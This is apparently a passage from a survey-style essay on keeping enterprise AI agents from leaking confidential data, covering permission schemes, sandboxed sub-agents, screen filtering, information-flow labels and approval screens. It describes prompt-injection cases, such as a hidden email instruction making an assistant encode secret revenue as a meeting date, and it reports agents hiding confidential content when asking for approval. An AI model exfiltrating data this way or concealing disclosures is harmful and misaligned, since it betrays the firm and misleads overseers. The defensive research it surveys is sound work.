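The simplest control is permission inheritance, where an agent can open only what its user can open. Copilot works this way. It takes little work to set up because the permissions already exist, but any mistakes in them carry over to the agent. It also doesn't account for who will read the agent's output. For example, an operations director's agent can open the restructuring plan because the director can, and those permissions don't stop it from quoting the plan to the facilities team.

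*Position* (Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Microsoft, proposes checking the permissions of everyone involved. When the agent drafts an email to the facilities team, it may retrieve only documents that both the director and the team can read. It needs the director's explicit consent to use anything else. If it sends messages without review, it has to leave that material out.

One of their examples shows why having the user review each draft isn't enough. An outsider's email contains a hidden instruction, and the assistant's reply suggests meeting on 7 May. The 7 stands for a project's confidential revenue of $7 million. The user sees an ordinary date and approves the message. Under the proposed rule, the assistant would never have retrieved the revenue figure, because the outsider had no right to read it.

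The same rule applies to fine-tuning, which means training a model further on an organisation's own documents. The model may repeat what it learned, so only people allowed to read all of those documents should be able to use it. Adding documents therefore tends to reduce the number of people who can use the model. Microsoft uses a version of this rule in Copilot Tuning, a product for training models on company data.

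Bhatt and colleagues argue for the rule but don't measure how much worse it makes the agent's work. The loss could be large when the agent writes to outsiders, who can read almost none of a firm's files. The rule can also make advice inside the firm worse. If someone in the property office asks about the lease, the agent won't open the closure plan, so its advice is worth 0.6 million instead of 1.6 million.

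Access can also depend on the task. Lahjouji and Colaco describe purpose-based access control, which compares the purpose of a request with the purpose for which the organisation collected the data. In *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) consider giving an agent new permissions for every task. If a programmer asks the agent to comment on issue 745 that the work is done, the only permissions it needs on the site are to open that page and write in the comment box.

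Those needs are hard to predict from a short request. Suppose the programmer then asks for a summary of the issue. The system can erase the agent's context and work out new permissions, but the agent loses what it has learned. Otherwise, the system has to change the permissions while the context contains text that an attacker may have written.

Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025) tested restricting an agent's tools in *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles*. Before each task, a model chose the tools the task would need, and the agent lost access to the rest. The success rate of prompt injection attacks fell from 44% to 9%, but average task completion also fell, from 84% to 71%, because the model sometimes excluded useful tools.

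### Between the agent's parts

AgentSandbox, designed by Zhang and colleagues, splits the agent in two. A persistent agent keeps the user's long-term profile and never communicates with outside services. For each task, it starts a short-lived agent that contacts those services and lasts only until the task is done. A data minimiser controls what information from the profile the short-lived agent can access. Other components check its messages to outside services and clean up its results before the persistent agent receives them.

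This partly solves the problem that nobody can tell whether a file is needed until they have read it. The persistent agent can read widely, while the short-lived agent, which is exposed to strangers, gets only a selection. An attacker who takes over the short-lived agent gets what it holds for that one task.

With GPT-4o, AgentSandbox completed an average of 82.0% of 97 office, banking, travel and messaging tasks, compared with 83.8% for an undefended agent. It cut the success rate of attacks from 44% to 4%. The test measured whether attackers could hijack the agent, not how often the minimiser passes on too much or too little in ordinary work. The minimiser relies on a model to judge what a task needs, and models have often misjudged that.

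*MINIM* puts a similar filter between a user's screen and a cloud model. An agent that operates a computer usually receives a description of everything on the screen, so a request to answer one email may also expose a login code in a notification. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MINIM*, trained a small local model to give each screen element two scores from 0 to 10, one for sensitivity and one for how necessary it is to the task. The software then applies fixed rules:

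- If necessity is below 1, it removes the element.
- If necessity is at least 1 and sensitivity is at least 5, it masks the value but keeps the element's place and function.
- Otherwise, it sends the element unchanged.

In tests on shopping, Reddit and Gmail pages, *MINIM* sent 12% of the page elements. It kept 94.9% of the ones critical to the task and exposed 10.1% as much irrelevant sensitive material as sending the whole screen would. General-purpose models given the same scoring instructions exposed 19% to 31%, and the largest, Llama 3.3 70B, exposed the most.

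The 94.9% is less reassuring for advice than for clicking buttons, because it counts masked elements as kept and an advisor can't use a diagnosis that reads "[REDACTED]". When Yu and colleagues removed those elements instead of masking them, the figure fell to 90.5%, which is closer to the share of critical elements that arrived intact. On tasks that mainly involved finding information, *MINIM* lost about one critical element in twelve even with masked ones counted as kept. The researchers didn't test whether an agent could complete the task with the elements that survived, and they didn't address what a provider could learn from many screens over time.

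### At the exit

Information-flow control attaches a label to each piece of data, and the label stays with the data wherever it goes. For an organisation, a useful label is the list of people who may read the data. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system that does this for agents. When the agent combines two documents, only people on both lists may read the result. Before a message goes out, an ordinary program, rather than the model, checks the recipients against the message's label and blocks the message if any of them is not on the list.

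FIDES also lets an agent use a document without reading it. The software stores the text under a name such as "email 1", and the agent can tell a tool to forward email 1. If the task depends on the contents, an isolated model with no tools reads the text and returns an answer in a fixed form, such as yes or no. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, so the organisation may choose to share it more widely than the full text.

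With suitable rules, FIDES stopped every prompt injection attack in its benchmark, but strict rules also block legitimate work. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports that in earlier tests on that benchmark, task completion fell by up to 30% when nobody was available to approve blocked actions.

The paper's own agent, Prudentia, is given the labels and rules and plans around them. With OpenAI's o4-mini, it completed 73.2% of tasks and needed about 19 human approvals across the whole set, while FIDES completed 75.7% and needed about 37. People should also review requests more carefully when there are fewer of them, since those who see too many start clicking "yes" without reading.

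These tests cover attacks more than discretion. For tools that send data out, Kolluri and colleagues' rules allow a message if every recipient may read its contents, or if no untrusted text influenced the decision to send it. If an agent misjudges what the facilities team should know and no attacker is involved, its message could still pass under the second condition. To enforce need-to-know, an organisation would have to apply the recipient rule every time, which would block more messages.

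### Why labels spread

Suppose the director's agent reads three documents. Directors, the property office and the lawyers may read the lease. Only directors and lawyers may read a letter of legal advice, and only directors and the personnel department may read the restructuring plan. After reading the lease and the letter, the agent can write only to directors and lawyers. Once it also reads the plan, it can write only to directors. It can't even tell the property office when the lease expires, although that office has the lease.

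The labels spread because nobody can normally tell which parts of a model's input affected its answer, so the safe assumption is that all of them did. After a few hours of work, an agent may be unable to send anything to anyone. Security researchers call this label creep or label explosion. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) warns that it can make agents unusable unless there are safe, automatic rules for relaxing labels.

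Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sightline*, measured how many of these labels are unnecessary. They examined calls to language models in software from 2,103 groups of related open-source projects. Between 12% and 14% of the inputs had no visible effect on the output, so most labels in that software were necessary. An office agent that retrieves many irrelevant files may have a larger share of unnecessary labels.

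Their tool estimates which inputs mattered from the model's attention to each one. When set to miss about 1% of the inputs that affected the output, it removed 44% to 66% of the needless labels, and about half in a test with an agent. This makes the system more usable but removes its strict guarantee. If 1,000 answers each drew on one secret, roughly ten would lose the label that should have stopped them.

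Labels can also fail when a secret affects what the agent does instead of what it writes. If the agent reads the closure plan and then books a removal firm, the booking suggests a closure even though it contains no words from the plan. Costa and colleagues chose not to block such leaks, because doing so would stop the agent from taking almost any visible action after reading something secret. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026), which introduces a competing tool, tested FIDES and found that it flagged a flow in 94 of 140 cases where no information had passed, and missed 23 of 40 where information had only influenced a decision.

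*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) proposes graded labels that estimate how much of a secret each output contains. Such labels would suit advice, where a recommendation may reveal a little about many documents. But someone would still have to decide how much an output may reveal.

### Where the message goes next

An agent often hands information to another agent, which passes it on. *Judging Before Propagation* (Wu, Delattre and Cao, October 2026) extends contextual integrity to such chains. The system starts with a map of which agent will send work to which. Before the system releases a fact, a model judges each step the fact would take, given what each recipient has already received.

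Suppose the director's agent briefs a personnel agent, which then instructs a removal firm's agent. The personnel agent is allowed to know why the desks are being removed, but the removal firm is not. The stricter "full-scope" mode withholds the reason from both. The automatic mode gives the reason to the personnel agent and filters it out of anything sent to the removal firm.

Wu and colleagues tested this on 144 invented cases. Each case had four agents, one or two of which worked for an attacker. The table shows results with Claude Haiku 4.5 doing the work and GPT-5.6 Luna judging the disclosures.

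| Protection | Improper disclosures per case | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8 | 81.0% |
| Check the first release, with the recipient's history | 10.5 | 83.3% |
| Check each transfer as it happens | 6.1 | 80.7% |
| Automatic mode | 1.5 | 80.0% |
| Full-scope mode | 0.6 | 77.9% |

Across three combinations of models, the automatic mode kept 84.4% to 98.8% of the unprotected system's score. Much of the variation came from the choice of judge. With Haiku as both worker and judge, accuracy fell from 81.0% to 68.4%, but it fell by only one point when Luna judged the same worker. The checks in automatic mode used about 133,000 tokens per case. The map also has to stay fixed during a task, which is a serious limit because agents often change their plans.

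### One agent, three set-ups

The plant closure shows how these designs affect advice. A director wants to know whether to renew the lease, and then wants a letter to the landlord. The agent could be built in three ways.

| Set-up | Value of the lease advice | What could get out |
|---|---|---|
| Reads everything, has no outside channel | 1.6 million | The closure, to anyone who sees the answer |
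| Reads only the lease file, sends freely | 0.6 million | The lease file, but not the board's paper |
| A reader sees everything, and a separate writer sends | 1.6 million | The lease file and the reader's choice |

An agent that can read widely but has no outside channel can explain that the firm should let the lease lapse because the plant is closing. An instruction planted in a document could still distort that advice, but it couldn't make the agent send the board's paper to a stranger. The block on outside channels has to cover web addresses that the software loads automatically, which EchoLeak used. Only directors should be able to ask about the lease, because the answer reveals the closure. Without an outside channel, the agent can't look up current rents, and somebody else has to send the letter.

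An agent that can read little but send freely can negotiate with the landlord and search the web. It will recommend renewing the lease, as would anyone who didn't know the plant was closing. A director can recover the full 1.6 million by asking for a conditional answer and applying it privately. An attacker could still get the firm's correspondence about the lease, and the restriction would fail if the director typed "because we're closing the plant" into the request.

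When an agent has a separate reader and writer, the reader sees the board's paper and chooses from a fixed list: renew for five years, ask for six months, or let the lease lapse. The writer drafts the letter from that choice and the lease file. It can't quote the board's paper because it never sees it.

But a short answer isn't necessarily safe. In the lease example, the right advice is to renew if the plant is staying and not otherwise, so a yes or no reveals the directors' whole decision. A one-bit limit does little to protect a secret that contains only 0.72 bits. The reader should therefore give its choice to the director, who decides when to pass it to the writer. No design can stop the landlord from learning something once the firm acts, but the directors can control when that happens.

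The separation also makes the letter less skilful. A writer that doesn't know about the closure might concede a longer term in exchange for a lower rent. The reader could add "accept nothing over twelve months", but then the writer has a strong clue to the closure, which the landlord may be able to draw out. The separate reader and writer seem the best of the three for a decision with a few clear options, but in a long negotiation it may be safer for a director to use the reader privately and write the letters personally.

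### Harmless facts that add up

Suppose the facilities team learns over a few weeks that the plant's training budget ends in June, that the firm hasn't renewed a maintenance contract, and that the canteen supplier has received notice. Each fact has an innocent explanation. Assume that each is three times as likely if the plant is closing as if it is staying open, and that they are otherwise unrelated. Someone who initially put the chance of closure at 20% would raise it to 43% after one fact, 69% after two and 87% after three.

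If the directors allow no message to raise suspicion above 50%, each of these facts passes when the agent checks it alone, but any two together exceed the limit.

Reader labels don't solve this. If the facilities team may read each of the three facts, it is on all three reader lists, so it may also read the facts combined. Lahjouji and Colaco found that information-flow control was the only mechanism in their survey that covered both combined facts and leakage across sessions. They recommend it to builders who can adopt only one advanced mechanism. To cover combined facts, it seems to need an extra rule that marks these facts as more secret together than any one of them is alone.

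The system by Wu and colleagues comes closer because it records what each recipient has received. Every case in their benchmark contains two pairs of facts that are sensitive only when combined. A real firm has no list of such pairs. A hundred facts make 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three, so a model would have to identify the dangerous groups itself. The record also covers only monitored channels, so it would not show that the facilities manager had heard about the canteen over lunch, or that two teams had compared notes.

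An organisation can still protect a few of its most important secrets this way. For a planned closure, for example, the directors could list the obvious clues in advance and have the system count how many each team receives.

### What the agent remembers

Memory makes both combination and label creep worse. If the agent helps the director with the closure on Monday and answers the facilities team on Thursday, a note from Monday may affect Thursday's answer, even if the note doesn't mention the closure. For example, "Prefers short leases for Dunmore" sounds like an ordinary preference, but it is based on the secret closure.

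AgentSandbox limits this by discarding the short-lived agent after each task, although the persistent agent keeps its memory. Information-flow control can instead store the label with the note. *SPA* (2026), a system for agents that work across many queries, checks a plan step by step before running it, starting from the labels on the data the agent already holds. A summary gets the labels of everything that went into it, and an isolated model can't remove a label by rewriting the text.

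That is safer than trusting the agent to remember where it learned something, but labels build up in a long-lived memory and go out of date. Once the firm announces the closure, somebody has to change the label on that fact and on the notes derived from it. A director who leaves should also lose access. Bhatt and colleagues list changing permissions among the problems still to solve.

### An advisor that needs the whole picture

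A chief executive may want an advisor that knows about the closure, a possible takeover, the personnel disputes and the cash position, because the best advice often depends on how they interact. Restricting the advisor to one subject at a time would defeat its purpose. But if it reads everything, the chief executive may be the only person allowed to see all of it. Under strict information-flow control, the advisor then can't send anything to anyone else without approval.

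That is a reasonable result. Such an advisor should have no way to send anything, and should keep its answers and memory separate from those of other staff. For errands, the chief executive can start a new agent that knows only its instruction, such as "have the third floor cleared by June 12". This takes more effort than letting the advisor do the errand, but a person decides what the rest of the firm learns.

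If the advisor writes those instructions, its request for the chief executive's approval may not mention everything they disclose. In Cyberhaven's test, agents often published confidential material without mentioning it when they asked for permission. The approval screen should therefore show the exact text and which files the agent drew on, as recorded by the software. Kolluri and colleagues suggest building such screens from labels, which an attacker can't alter. They also have a person approve each message, rather than letting the agent request a general release of a secret, because whether a disclosure is appropriate depends so much on the situation.

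The advisor is still a single place where an attacker or a court could find everything, and a cloud provider would receive all of it. A local model is probably most justified for an executive's advisor.

### Rules or judgement?

A fixed rule gives the same answer however someone asks, but a clever request can change a model's judgement. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that even if a gatekeeper is right 99% of the time, an attacker can look for the 1% of cases it gets wrong, and can try repeatedly.

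Almheiri, Kongrat and colleagues (2025), in *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations*, trained models to grant or refuse requests according to the asker's role. On one dataset, even the model with the fewest wrongful approvals granted about 18% of unauthorised requests. The models were small, and the test was unusually hard because the researchers had assigned ordinary questions to roles by similarity of topic, which often made the right answer far from obvious. Still, an access list would be a much safer way to decide who may open a file.

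Need-to-know can also be enforced when an agent sends information. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) presents a system called FlowSeal, which labels records by where they came from. A program outside the model checks every attempt to write or share. Across eight kinds of attack, between 0% and 3.3% of the sensitive items leaked. FlowSeal scored 72.4% for usefulness on ordinary tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best defence that relied on instructions to the model, which is a small loss for an organisation with serious secrets.

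FlowSeal still uses a model to decide whether a proposed message reveals a protected record by paraphrasing it, because a list of forbidden phrases couldn't do that reliably. But this model receives only the records and the message, not the conversation, so the person asking can't argue with it, and the agent can't skip the check. This seems a better use of judgement than asking the agent to check its own messages while it is trying to finish the task.

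The agent still needs judgement to choose which permitted facts belong in a message, because an access list can't settle that.

Finally, none of these rules will protect a confidential paper that someone has left in a folder open to all staff, because its label lists everyone as a permitted reader. A model that reads the paper might detect that it shouldn't be there. Using the model to find and report such files before the agent goes into service would be more useful than relying on it as the last defence once somebody asks about the lease.
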